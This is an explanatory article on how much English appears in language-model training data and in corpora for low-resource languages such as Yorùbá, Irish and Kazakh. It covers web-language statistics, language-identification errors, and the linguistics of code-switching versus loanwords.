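# English in the training data of language models for low-resource languages: data share, code-switching and loanwords in vocabularies

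## What are low-resource languages, vocabularies, code-switching and loanwords?

*Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages* (Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, 2019) estimates that about 135,000 of the 150,000 words in fastText's published Yorùbá vocabulary are not Yorùbá. They come from English, French, Arabic and other languages. fastText is a widely used language-processing tool whose makers built its word lists from online text. Yorùbá is one of the three major languages of Nigeria and is also spoken in Benin, Togo and Sierra Leone.

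Software that processes language, including the large language models behind chatbots, learns from collections of text, much of it in English. When a language has little text of its own, English makes up a large part of the training material it shares with other languages. English words and passages also appear in text labeled as that language. Researchers have run experiments on both, and the results don't all agree. Understanding them requires some terms from computing and linguistics.

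### Text, tokens and vectors

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first training stage, it adjusts its internal numbers to better predict a very large body of text, called a corpus. Later stages, called fine-tuning, adapt the model to instructions or to a particular task and usually use far less text. A model's ability in Yorùbá therefore depends heavily on what its pretraining corpus contained.

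Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte, the unit in which computers store text. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, the model learns an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, often several hundred long. Training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts, so the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse" end up close together.

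In a word-level vocabulary, every distinct spelling has its own entry, and a word that is not on the list has no vector. This is a bigger problem for Yorùbá than for most languages because its spelling marks tone with accents and some sounds with a dot below the letter. For example, *owó* means "money" and *òwò* means "business". Alabi and colleagues point out that most Yorùbá text in the public domain leaves out many of these marks. A word-level list then treats *owó* and the unmarked *owo* as unrelated entries, and the unmarked form represents several different words. English words that appear often enough in the corpus also get entries.

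A subword vocabulary holds shorter pieces, mostly frequent sequences of letters, and the tokenizer assembles rarer words from them. A list without "unkindly" might still cover it with "un", "kind" and "ly". Absar (2025) notes in *Fine-Tuning Cross-Lingual LLMs for POS Tagging in Code-Switched Contexts* that this helps with mixed-language text, because a word that was not in the model's training data can still be split into pieces that were. However, one word may then correspond to several vectors, and Absar, who needed one per word, averaged them. fastText falls between a word list and a subword vocabulary, since it keeps a list of words but also learns vectors for the letter sequences inside each word. Large multilingual models generally have one subword vocabulary for all their languages, so English and Yorùbá pieces have to share a limited number of places.

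Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Researchers often use it to study cross-lingual alignment, the degree to which a model gives similar vectors to words or sentences with the same meaning in different languages, such as English "book" and Yorùbá *ìwé*. Many researchers expect alignment to help cross-lingual transfer, which is an improvement in one language that comes from training on another.

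Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text held out from its training, so lower is better. If a model gives the two tokens of a test text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so the scores of models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

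### Which languages count as low-resource

For pretraining, a low-resource language is one with little digital text available. Yorùbá is an example, although it has more than 50 million speakers. Alabi and colleagues gathered what Yorùbá text they could find in 2019, and their fifteen sources contained about 12.8 million tokens in total. Publications by Jehovah's Witnesses made up 10.6 million of these, while the Yorùbá Wikipedia had only 129,075, about the length of a long novel. Dutch has fewer than half as many speakers, yet *FineWeb2* (2025), a very large multilingual collection of web text, contains about 75 billion words of it. The ratio of nearly 6,000 to one is only a rough guide to the gap, because it compares a collection that a few researchers put together by hand with a web crawl.

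Researchers use the term more loosely. For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), Nigatu and colleagues searched computational linguistics and speech conferences for papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract, and read 150 of them closely. They found no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited missing software tools, a shortage of linguists or native speakers, and poverty or political neglect. "Data" itself had several meanings. Papers cited a lack of labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task) far more often than a lack of digitised or online text.

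Researchers have proposed numerical thresholds, but none is generally accepted. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) sets its threshold at 0.1% of online content and notes that no universal cut-off exists. The best-known classification, by Joshi and colleagues (2020), sorts languages into six classes by the amount of labelled data in two large repositories and the number of Wikipedia articles. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) identifies it as the only quantitative scheme among those it reviews.

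Some researchers would rather drop the term "low-resource". Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, collected published work that had called Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Japanese, Dutch and Finnish low-resourced, and concluded that the label can fit any language. He argued that material exists for languages with millions of speakers and that researchers should collect it. His complaint about usage is fair, but part of the confusion comes from a different sense of the term. In about 27% of the papers that Nigatu and colleagues classified, "low-resource" described a task or subject area without labelled data. Dutch, for example, can lack annotated medical records and still have 75 billion words to pretrain on. Hämäläinen's advice to collect material is also harder to follow for pretraining, which needs more text than any small team can write or annotate.

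### Switching and borrowing

Code-switching, which is common among bilingual people, is the use of two languages within one conversation, document or sentence. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, describes it as ubiquitous on social media and poorly represented in pretraining data. A loanword is a word from another language that has become part of the borrowing language's lexicon. It is hard to tell a one-word switch from a loanword.

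Poplack (1980), in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, developed a test for code-switching while studying the speech of twenty Puerto Rican residents of one New York neighbourhood. She asked how far the English material had adapted to Spanish pronunciation, word endings and syntax. In *Es posible que te mogueen* ("They might mug you"), the verb comes from English "mug" but has adapted in all three ways, so she classed the sentence as plain Spanish. In *No creo que son fifty-dollar suede ones*, the English part has adapted in none of them, so it is a switch. An English sentence in a strong Spanish accent is also a switch, because only the pronunciation is Spanish.

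Poplack also proposed two constraints on where speakers can switch. They do not switch between a root and an ending, so a form like *eat-iendo* (English "eat" with the Spanish equivalent of "-ing") should not occur unless the root has first taken on Spanish sounds. They also tend to switch where the word order of the two languages lines up. One of her speakers said "I told him that *pa' que la trajera ligero*" ("so that he would bring it fast"), switching at a clause boundary that matches in both languages.

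Other linguists start from the grammatical frame of the sentence. In Myers-Scotton's model, described in *Uniform structure* (2005), the two languages in a mixed clause have unequal roles. The matrix language supplies the frame, meaning the order of elements and the endings that mark agreement, while the embedded language supplies inserted words and the occasional whole phrase. One of her Swahili-English examples is *Father yake ana Datsun ya red*, "His father has a red Datsun". The frame is Swahili throughout. As in monolingual Swahili, *yake* ("his") follows "father", and "red" follows "Datsun" with the linking word *ya* between them.

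Computational work often replaces this analysis with a count. Absar, for instance, defines the matrix language of a text as the one with the most tokens. This gives a sensible answer for a Hindi-English message in which seven of the eleven tokens are Hindi. But the sentence about the Datsun has three words from each language if the brand name counts as English, so its matrix language has to be determined from the grammar.

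The two approaches can also label the same word differently. Myers-Scotton analyses a Xhosa sentence from South Africa as code-switching because the English verb "treat" appears in it with Xhosa prefixes and suffixes (*ba-treat-w-e*, "that they be treated"). On Poplack's criteria, a root that had also taken on Xhosa sounds would be a loan. Matras (2021), in *Borrowing*, places borrowing and code-switching on a continuum. It runs from words that people use regularly, for their plain meaning and without any command of the source language, to foreign words that bilinguals choose on the spot for conversational effect.

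Poplack and Dion (2012), in *Myths and facts about loanword development*, followed English-origin words in Quebec French over 61 years to test the common assumption that loanwords begin as code-switches and adapt gradually. They rejected the assumption because they found that single English words take on French grammar abruptly. The argument has gone on for decades, and Poplack (2013) noted in *The second decade (1973–1983)* that her 1980 article was the most cited paper in its journal's history and that the attacks on it had never stopped.

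Anyone who labels a corpus has to decide what counts as a loanword and what counts as code-switching. *Loanword or Switch?* (Savelyev, 2026) does this for online messages from Kazakhstan, where most people speak both Kazakh and Russian and both languages use the Cyrillic alphabet. It labels *Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді* (roughly "Well done, courier, delivered on time") as mixed because the message joins a Russian clause to a Kazakh one. It labels *Качествосы жақсы, арзан* ("The quality is good, it's cheap") as Kazakh because the Russian noun *качество* ("quality") takes the Kazakh suffix *-сы*. This rule follows Poplack, but Myers-Scotton's model could well treat the second message as a switch. Savelyev concedes that Russian nouns without Kazakh endings remain hard to classify, and that he did all the labelling alone, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed.

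English words can change considerably when Yorùbá borrows them. "Doctor" is *dókítà*. Yorùbá has no *p* sound, allows no consonant clusters and does not end a syllable on an ordinary consonant. Aziza and Utulu (2006), in *Loanword Phonology*, show speakers reshaping English words to fit: "paper" becomes *bébà*, "bread" *búrẹ́dì* and "table" *tébù*. Yorùbá does not borrow the English name for every new thing. A keyboard, for example, is *pátákó ìtẹ̀wé*, literally "typing board". Some loans also develop forms that English never had. Swahili speakers in Tanzania turned "mudguard" into *madigadi*, and because *ma-* is a Swahili plural prefix, a single mudguard became a *digadi*.

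Speakers do not always adapt loanwords fully. Adebayo (2025), in *What contact did to Yoruba morphosyntax*, records both *táímù wa* and *táím wa* for "our time". Only the first has the final vowel usual in Yorùbá. He also found speakers adding the English plural *-s* to native words, as in *ewébẹ̀ẹ̀s*, "vegetables". A word-level vocabulary would list *táímù*, *táím* and English "time" as three separate words.

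### Three kinds of English in a corpus

Discussions of "English in the data" often run together three things that have different causes and call for different treatment.

English can appear in a multilingual corpus as whole documents, such as an English news article that the model reads in the same pretraining run as Yorùbá ones. The corpus builders know that these documents are English and usually want them there. The English share is the percentage of the corpus that is English, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured in pages, documents, bytes or tokens. The choice of unit can make a large difference. *FineWeb2*, which leaves out English, has about 8% more words of Russian than of Mandarin, but its Russian text takes up 2.4 times as much disk space.

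English passages inside a document in another language may be an untranslated paragraph, a website menu, or a bilingual writer's switch in mid-sentence. Alabi and colleagues found a good number of English words in the Wikipedia edition for Twi, a language of Ghana. Contamination is text in one language inside a corpus labelled as another, including whole English pages with the wrong label. Corpus builders look for it with language identification (LID) software, which labels the language of a text automatically. Whether a bilingual's deliberate switches count as contamination depends on whether the builders want the language as it appears in books or as its speakers write it.

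English-derived words that belong to the other language are not contamination under any definition. *Dókítà* is a Yorùbá word, so a filter strict enough to remove it also removes legitimate Yorùbá text. Such words are common enough to matter. When native speakers translated 446 English words into Yorùbá for Alabi and colleagues, 61 of the translations were respellings of the English, mostly names of countries and places. Spelling identifies these as Yorùbá, but it can't identify the six terms that the translators left unchanged, including "jazz", "rock" and "FBI".

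## How much of the training text is English?

English accounts for about half of all websites, about 40% of the pages that corpus builders collect from the web, and about two thirds of the tokens in the pretraining corpus of one recent multilingual model. These figures differ partly because they are shares of different things and partly because building a corpus changes the mix of languages.

### Websites

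The most familiar figure comes from W3Techs, which surveys the technology that websites use. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of sites on 15 August 2026, compared with 6.0% for Spanish and 5.9% for German. These percentages cover only sites whose language W3Techs knows. English has a larger share of the busiest sites, with 58.6% of the top 1,000 in March 2026.

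In W3Techs' yearly series, English peaked at 63.6% early in the 2020s and then lost about 14 points. Much of the movement in the series is more likely to come from changes in how W3Techs samples or classifies sites than from the web rapidly becoming more diverse. In the same series, German drops from 6.0% to 2.0% and climbs back to 6.0%, and Japanese drops from 5.7% to 1.9% and climbs back to 5.1%. Publishing in those languages probably did not fall and recover that much within a few years.

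Counting websites gives a site with one page the same weight as a site with a million. OBDILCI, a group that studies the presence of languages online, also objects that such counts can miss languages on multilingual sites. If a hotel has its site in English, French and Spanish, and a survey files it under English, the French and Spanish pages aren't counted. W3Techs' shares for the languages it lists add up to 99.6%, which suggests that it files most sites under a single language.

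In April 2026 OBDILCI surveyed the million most visited sites with a program that takes account of each site's other language versions. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) reports that 22% of their pages are in English and estimates 20% to 27% for the whole web. These figures are rougher than the announcement suggests. OBDILCI's rule is to divide the ordinary English figure by the average number of language versions per site, and it presents 22% as a match for 56% divided by 3, which is actually 19%. For the whole web, OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts the average at 1.6 versions per site. Dividing W3Techs' 49.5% by 1.6 gives about 31%, above OBDILCI's range. Still, allowing for translated versions should lower the English share, so 49.5% is probably too high an estimate of English pages.

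### Pages in Common Crawl

Many model builders start their training sets with web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new collection about once a month. The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl labels their language with Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), a program that recognises 160 languages and returns up to three for each page. Common Crawl runs only HTML pages through the detector, and its published language table uses only the first language returned for each page. Counted this way, English has 42.1% of pages, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

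The crawl files contain more detail than the table. Common Crawl's *August Crawl Archive Introduces Language Annotations* (2018) included a sample record for a page whose text CLD2 classified as 93% Chinese and 5% English, but the table lists that page only as Chinese.

Many pages are like this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used Common Crawl's labels to sort pages from August 2026, and estimated that 35.9% were in English only, 25.0% in English and at least one other language, and 37.3% in other languages only. The remaining 1.7% had no recorded language. English therefore appears on about 61% of pages. If English comes first on 42.1% of pages, including those in English only, then mixed pages with English first are only about 6% of all pages, and mixed pages with English second or third are about 19%. That 19% would make up about a third of the pages the table treats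 as non-English, though the fraction is approximate because the two figures come from different samples. A builder who collects pages by their first language will therefore also collect a good deal of English.

Another limit is that the detector recognises only some of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. Vaughan (2025), in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*, names Acehnese, Buginese and Sardinian among those that CLD2 cannot recognise. A page in Sardinian will therefore have no label or the label of another language. CLD2 does recognise Irish, which Vaughan puts at 0.0069% of the September 2025 crawl. That crawl had 2.39 billion pages, so about 165,000 were in Irish, compared with roughly a billion in English.

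Two other counts, made with different software, are also near 40%. *FineWeb2* extracted the text of each page in almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2013 and 2024. About 40% of the resulting documents passed the filter for FineWeb, an earlier English collection. The filter keeps a document if a language identifier is at least 65% confident that it is English, so the remaining 60% can include English documents that the software was unsure about. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.357 billion news articles that Common Crawl has gathered since 2016. One classifier labels 506.8 million of them (37%) as English, and another labels 521.3 million (38%).

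### Tokens in a training corpus

The English share can rise steeply between the crawl and the finished corpus. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center on 35 languages, all European, plus computer code. Unusually, the paper includes exact token counts for each language. English makes up 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, which is 67%, or 70% without code and mathematics.

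Irish has 638 million tokens, about 0.01% of the corpus. Training made one pass over the corpus, so it used about 6,456 English tokens for every Irish one. It also used 245 times as much computer code as Irish. The six smallest languages (Maltese, Welsh, Irish, Serbo-Croatian, Norwegian Nynorsk and Occitan) together have 4.0 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the corpus.

The corpus has a much higher share of English than the crawl, partly because more good English text is available to add. Tamayo and colleagues' list of sources includes English-only collections of educational web pages, books, patents, film subtitles and mathematics. Builders can also raise the share of a language they care about. Danish had 2.5 times as many pages as Catalan in the September 2025 crawl, but this Barcelona corpus has 2.1 times as many Catalan tokens as Danish ones. Basque has 7.0 billion tokens, nearly as many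 as Estonian, although its share of pages in the crawl is about a quarter of Estonian's. More than a dozen of the listed sources are specifically Basque, including two newspapers, the Basque Parliament and several official gazettes. Apart from collections that cover many languages, the listed Irish sources are a set of grammatically annotated sentences and a corpus of English-Irish legislation.

Token counts are also biased, because a language gets more tokens for the same text when the tokenizer splits its words into more pieces. If the tokenizer splits Irish words more often than English ones, the Irish share would look larger than it is.

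The datasets that developers share online are also mostly in English. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, and multilingual datasets that include English make up another 29.8%. English-only datasets also account for 79.4% of downloads.

Developers of the leading commercial models have generally not published a table like the one for MrBERT, so outsiders cannot calculate the English share of the training text for the Claude, Gemini or GPT models in use in 2026. The public information is mostly about sources, and much of it is old. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that at least 64% used filtered Common Crawl data. It also notes that more than 80% of the training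 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, came from such data. The English share cannot be inferred from these figures. MrBERT also drew on Common Crawl, through *FineWeb2* and other collections, but its English share was far from the crawl's 40%.

### What the low-resource text consists of

Text in low-resource languages also comes from a narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 language-script pairs, counting Standard Arabic in Arabic letters and in Latin letters separately. For 1,320 of these pairs, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Only 1,226 pairs have more than 100 documents, and only 203 have at least 10,000.

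The paper gives two reasons for the high share of religious text. Many languages have little other text online, and the language identifier was trained on narrow sources for many of them, often the Bible alone. An identifier trained on a language only through scripture may not recognise it in a football forum, and the forum is then left out of the corpus. The 70% could therefore overstate how religious the online text in these languages is, although nobody can tell by how much from the finished corpus.

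The Yorùbá text that Alabi and colleagues gathered by hand had the same problem, since most of it came from Jehovah's Witnesses. Such a corpus contains plenty of formal, translated religious prose but very little of how people argue, joke or describe an illness. English training text contains many examples of all of these. Even for the two specialised versions of MrBERT, which the Barcelona team built for English and Spanish, English made up 79.5% of the legal training text and 84.7% of the biomedical training text.

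### Shares of text and shares of speakers

A large English share would be less remarkable if it matched the share of people who speak English. The table below compares page shares with speaker shares, using figures from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. The last column gives their ratio.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of world population that speaks it | Pages relative to speakers |
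|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic, but fewer than German or Japanese. The 18.5% includes the many people who speak English as a second language, and they write a lot of the English web. The Chinese share may be an undercount. OBDILCI found a similarly low Chinese figure in its own count and suspects that lists of popular websites miss the sites that people in China visit.

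The gap is even wider for some widely spoken languages. Bengali has about 285 million speakers, roughly 3.5% of the world's population, but W3Techs finds it on only 0.1% of websites. In *Structural Silence*, Roy and Roy (2026) calculate that English has 67 training tokens for every Bengali token. They acknowledge that the ratio compares the Bengali part of an Indian corpus with a separate English collection, so it indicates only an order of magnitude.

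The number of speakers is also a poor predictor of a language's share of the data when that share is small. Punjabi has more than 100 million speakers but accounts for 0.0074% of Common Crawl pages in Vaughan's list, almost the same as Irish, which about two million people can speak to some degree.

### Adding pages in other languages

Some of the imbalance comes from how Common Crawl finds pages. It starts from a set of known addresses, called seeds, and follows links outward, so it tends to miss communities that few of its seeds link to. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and launched the Web Languages Project, which asks speakers of other languages to submit addresses of sites they know. Vaughan reports that by September 2025, 67 people had contributed and the project had added more than 4,700 addresses. This is a tiny number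 compared with the more than two billion pages in a crawl, although each address can lead to many more pages in the same language.

A larger donation came from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how ten native Arabic speakers spent about four months rating 30,000 web domains, based on 20 sampled articles from each. Common Crawl then removed domains that the annotators or a language model had rejected, along with low-quality and unreachable ones, which left 19,001. Common Crawl looked up the rest in its three most recent crawls and found only 8,772 (46%), even though the institute had extracted the whole list from older Common Crawl archives. Of those found, 801 no longer contained detectable Arabic. The final list has 18,200 domains for use in future crawls.

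Common Crawl is also working on its language labels. In early 2026 it released CommonLID, a test set for language identification made with several partner organisations. It contains more than 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages, annotated by volunteers. The long-term aim is a small classifier that the crawler can use while it runs to choose which sites to pursue based on their language. CommonLID currently covers fewer languages than CLD2, and it will not directly help the thousands that neither includes.

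## How do English words get into a low-resource language's corpus?

An English word can end up in a Yorùbá corpus because software mislabelled an English page as Yorùbá. It can also come from a website menu, a footnote, a brand name or a bad machine translation on an otherwise Yorùbá page. Or a Yorùbá speaker may have switched into English or used a loanword. Corpus builders generally want to remove mislabelled pages and keep loanwords, but their software often can't tell the two apart.

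### Pages with the wrong label

Language identification fails for rare languages largely because so few pages are written in them. Suppose a crawl has 1 billion pages, of which 100,000, or 0.01%, are in language X (a slightly larger share than Irish has in Common Crawl). A language identifier recognises 95% of the pages in X (its recall) and wrongly assigns to X 0.1% of the pages in other languages (its false-positive rate). It finds 95,000 of the pages in X, but it also adds about 1 million of the 999.9 million other pages. The resulting corpus has about 1,095,000 pages, and its precision, the share of pages that really are in X, is about 9%.

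Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. If x is the share of the web in the target language, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

The same identifier would have 99.9% precision in a test where half of the pages were in X. In the crawl, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reaching 90% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.001%, or one error per 95,000 pages not in X.

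Real identifiers have error rates in this range. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them. On 76 languages that seven of the eight cover, GlotLID, an open identifier for nearly 2,000 languages, had the lowest average false-positive rate, 0.1%. CLD3, the successor to the detector that Common Crawl uses, averaged 1.4%. Over a wider set of 1,351 languages, GlotLID's rate was 0.006%, which would raise precision in the example to about 61%. But that average makes GlotLID look more accurate than it is, because for most of the rarest languages both the test text and GlotLID's training text come from the Bible.

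Caswell and colleagues saw the effect when they ran a language identifier on about 100 billion documents from a crawl at Google. The identifier covered 224 languages and had a median F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.8 out of 100 in tests. The researchers asked people who knew the languages or closely related ones to check samples. In the median language they checked, only about 5% of the sentences were in the right language.

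Some of the errors came from coincidences of spelling. Language identifiers of this kind count short letter sequences, and "essa", "ess" and "sa" are very common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Half of the "Oromo" corpus was English sentences that contained "essay" at least three times. Misidentification is a more lasting problem for Nigerian Pidgin, because much of its vocabulary is English and English pages vastly outnumber Pidgin ones.

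False positives aren't always English. In the same crawl, the "Aymara" corpus was mostly garbled text from pages with non-standard fonts, and the "Fula" corpus was full of web addresses. Most of the "Uyghur" corpus was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the identifier had been trained to recognise only in Cyrillic. Because the identifier has to assign each page to a language it was trained on, it often labels a page in any other language as one that looks similar.

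*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found such errors in corpora that people were already using. The audit covered samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five public collections, checked with the help of 51 volunteers. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half of the sampled lines were usable, and in 15 none were. Of the 87, 67 came from collections of translated sentence pairs, where a wrong translation also counted as a failure, and the other 20 were among the 99 ordinary text corpora. The "Shona" part of the mC4 collection was largely Kinyarwanda, and much of its "Hawaiian" was Twi.

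These problems had gone mostly unreported because cleaner data in the large languages masked them. In mC4, 16% of the sampled lines were in the wrong language when every language counted equally, but only 2.3% when Kreutzer and colleagues weighted languages by size. About 63% of mC4's sentences are in its eight largest languages, all nearly clean, so a spot check of the whole collection would have found little wrong. The oddest errors were in JW300, a collection of texts from the website of Jehovah's Witnesses. It had files labelled with the codes of 48 sign languages, but they held written text, mostly in English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" file, for example, was in English. The pages they came from probably had videos with sign-language interpreters.

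Language identifiers have improved in the several years since the audit, but the problem remains. While building *FineWeb2*, the team noticed 2 terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. Most of it was English and German. They had expected this text to be caught by another filter, which discards any document with fewer than two of a language's most common words. But the filter removed very little, because its list of common Dagbani words contained many English ones.

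The team traced the English words to Wikipedia, where they had counted word frequencies. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy whole English articles to translate later, and some standard pages stay in English. The team then removed articles that their language identifier classified as English with at least 70% confidence, articles in the wrong script, and the notes and references. With a new word list from the cleaned Wikipedia, the filter removed more than 99% of the text labeled as Dagbani. Developers often train language identifiers on Wikipedia too, so untranslated articles may also be why the software mislabeled English as Dagbani.

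### How well identifiers do on web text

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built the CommonLID benchmark because most test sets consist of clean text, such as professional translations. They used existing language identifiers and an older web collection to find pages that were probably in each language, then asked speakers to mark which lines were in that language. GlotLID averaged an F1 of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences, over the languages it covers, but 68.6 on CommonLID. CLD2, the older detector that Common Crawl uses for its page labels, averaged 79.3 on CommonLID, but that average covers 68 languages and GlotLID's covers 96. In a separate comparison on a set of African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6.

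Only 78 of the benchmark's 109 languages have 100 lines or more, and Irish has only one line. Because software chose the pages, text that no language identifier recognises had little chance of being included, so the true accuracy on languages with such text could well be lower than measured.

### English on genuine pages

Menus and other standard website text, known as boilerplate, put English on pages whose main text is in another language. Volunteers labelling text for the CommonLID benchmark variously marked the line "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese, Swahili and English, probably because some of them labelled whole pages at once. So many English lines ended up in other languages' data that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran an automatic English filter over the benchmark. They exempted Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because the filter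 mistook too many genuine lines in those languages for English.

Quotations and references also bring in English, which a scholar would not call an error. A Yorùbá article about Nigerian politics, for example, may well cite English-language newspapers. But these citations can mislead language-identification software. The post announcing Common Crawl's *CommonLID* benchmark (2026) shows a reference to an English article about how Nigeria's states got their names, which a language identifier had labelled as Dagbani. The *FineWeb2* team's finding about Wikipedia suggests one possible reason, since an identifier trained on Dagbani articles with English footnotes may have learned to label such footnotes as Dagbani.

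Names don't belong to any particular language. In *Multilingual Identification of English Code-Switching*, Sterner (2024) trained software on existing corpora of mixed-language social media posts to find English words inside other languages. In the four corpora that pair English with Hindi, Spanish, Nepali or German, names made up between 1.9% and 6.4% of the tokens. Sterner trained a separate program to find names and replaced their language labels with a name label. Without such a step, a Swahili sentence that mentions Manchester United would look partly English.

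Machine translation is the least measured route. Website owners can translate a page into dozens of languages at almost no cost, and a weak system may leave English words where it has no translation. *FineWeb2* notes that many tests for models in other languages are machine-translated, and that some may still have English words in their questions. One Filipino line in the 2021 audit reads *Pinakabagong mga Artikulo Smell Stop*, for "Latest Smell Stop Articles". It has Filipino grammar around an untranslated English product name, but the line doesn't show whether a person, a template or a translation program produced it. Kreutzer and colleagues did not estimate how much of their text was written by machines, and listed this as an important gap. They warned that such text could introduce errors and make a translation system's patterns look typical of the language. The share has probably grown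 since 2021, because language models have made it cheap to produce text in many languages.

### Code-switched text

Code-switching brings English into a corpus because people mix English with their own language when they write. Most language identifiers divide a total probability of 1 among all the languages they cover and report the most likely one, so a message that is half Yorùbá and half English gets one label, often with low confidence. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested identifiers on mixed text in ten language pairs and checked whether the two most likely languages were the right two. The best score was 16%, for Basque and Spanish, and most were close to zero. The identifiers found one of the two languages in about half the cases, and they favoured dominant languages such as English. Some Yorùbá-English messages may therefore end up in the English corpus.

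Labelling each word separately is unreliable because a single word gives a language identifier little information. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) reports that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences and 0.31 for single words. GlotLID also labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. An existing method, MaskLID, instead identifies the main language of a sentence, sets aside every word that could plausibly belong to that language, and runs the identifier again on the rest. In a Turkish message from the paper that includes *arkadaşlarla walking yaparken* ("while walking with friends"), MaskLID sets aside the Turkish words, and the identifier recognises "walking" and the message's other English words as English.

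Radoła and colleagues retrained the language identifier that MaskLID uses on single words as well as sentences. Combined with MaskLID, the retrained identifier found exactly the right languages for 39% of mixed sentences and 96% of sentences in one language. Another method they propose improves on that. Much of the mixed text on the web probably still goes unrecognised, which Radoła and colleagues argue leaves it underrepresented in training data.

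Words that mix two languages are even harder to identify. Sterner's software scored an F1 of 96 to 99 on English words in its four training language pairs, but only 43 to 62 on words that combine English with another language, such as an English root with a German ending. The mixed-word scores are very rough because they rest on only 14 to 48 test words per pair. Sterner also points out that researchers working on low-resource languages need a good identifier to collect mixed text, but need labelled mixed text to train one.

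### Testing the loanword boundary in Kazakh

The most direct test of whether software can separate loanwords from code-switching concerns Russian rather than English. Savelyev wanted to study sentiment in messages that mix Kazakh and Russian, and needed to find them automatically among more than 420,000 texts from Telegram and online reviews. His labelling rule treats a Russian noun with a Kazakh ending as Kazakh.

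Savelyev first used a simple rule to find messages that mixed Kazakh and Russian. The two languages share most of the Cyrillic alphabet, but each has some letters of its own, so the rule called a message mixed if it contained letters unique to each. It flagged 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages. When Savelyev checked these by hand, only 460 actually switched between the languages, a precision of 1.66%. The rest were mostly Kazakh messages with Russian loanwords.

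He then labelled 3,076 messages himself: 1,077 mixed, 1,000 Russian and 999 Kazakh. He compared a range of systems on a test set of 461 messages, and the table shows the main ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Macro-F1 | Precision on mixed messages | Recall on mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeLI, a word-list identifier | 0.697 | 0.589 | 0.534 |
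| HeLI after removing shared loanwords | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| fastText identifier | 0.709 | 0.658 | 0.491 |
| HeLI on two- and three-word windows | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.689 |
| Counts of three-letter sequences | 0.880 | 0.942 | 0.708 |
| Lingua, a general-purpose identifier | 0.886 | 0.768 | 0.988 |
| XLM-R, a multilingual language model, fine-tuned | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Deleting a list of Russian loanwords in Kazakh did not help, and HeLI still labelled 80 of the mixed messages as Russian. Running it on overlapping groups of two and three words fixed 69 of those. In five of the other 11, a single Kazakh word was surrounded by Russian ones, so every group containing it was labelled Russian. In most of the rest, HeLI labelled short Kazakh phrases as Kyrgyz or another language. The letter-sequence method got 293 of the 300 single-language messages right but found only 114 of the 161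 mixed ones. Only XLM-R, which uses the whole message as context, did well on everything.

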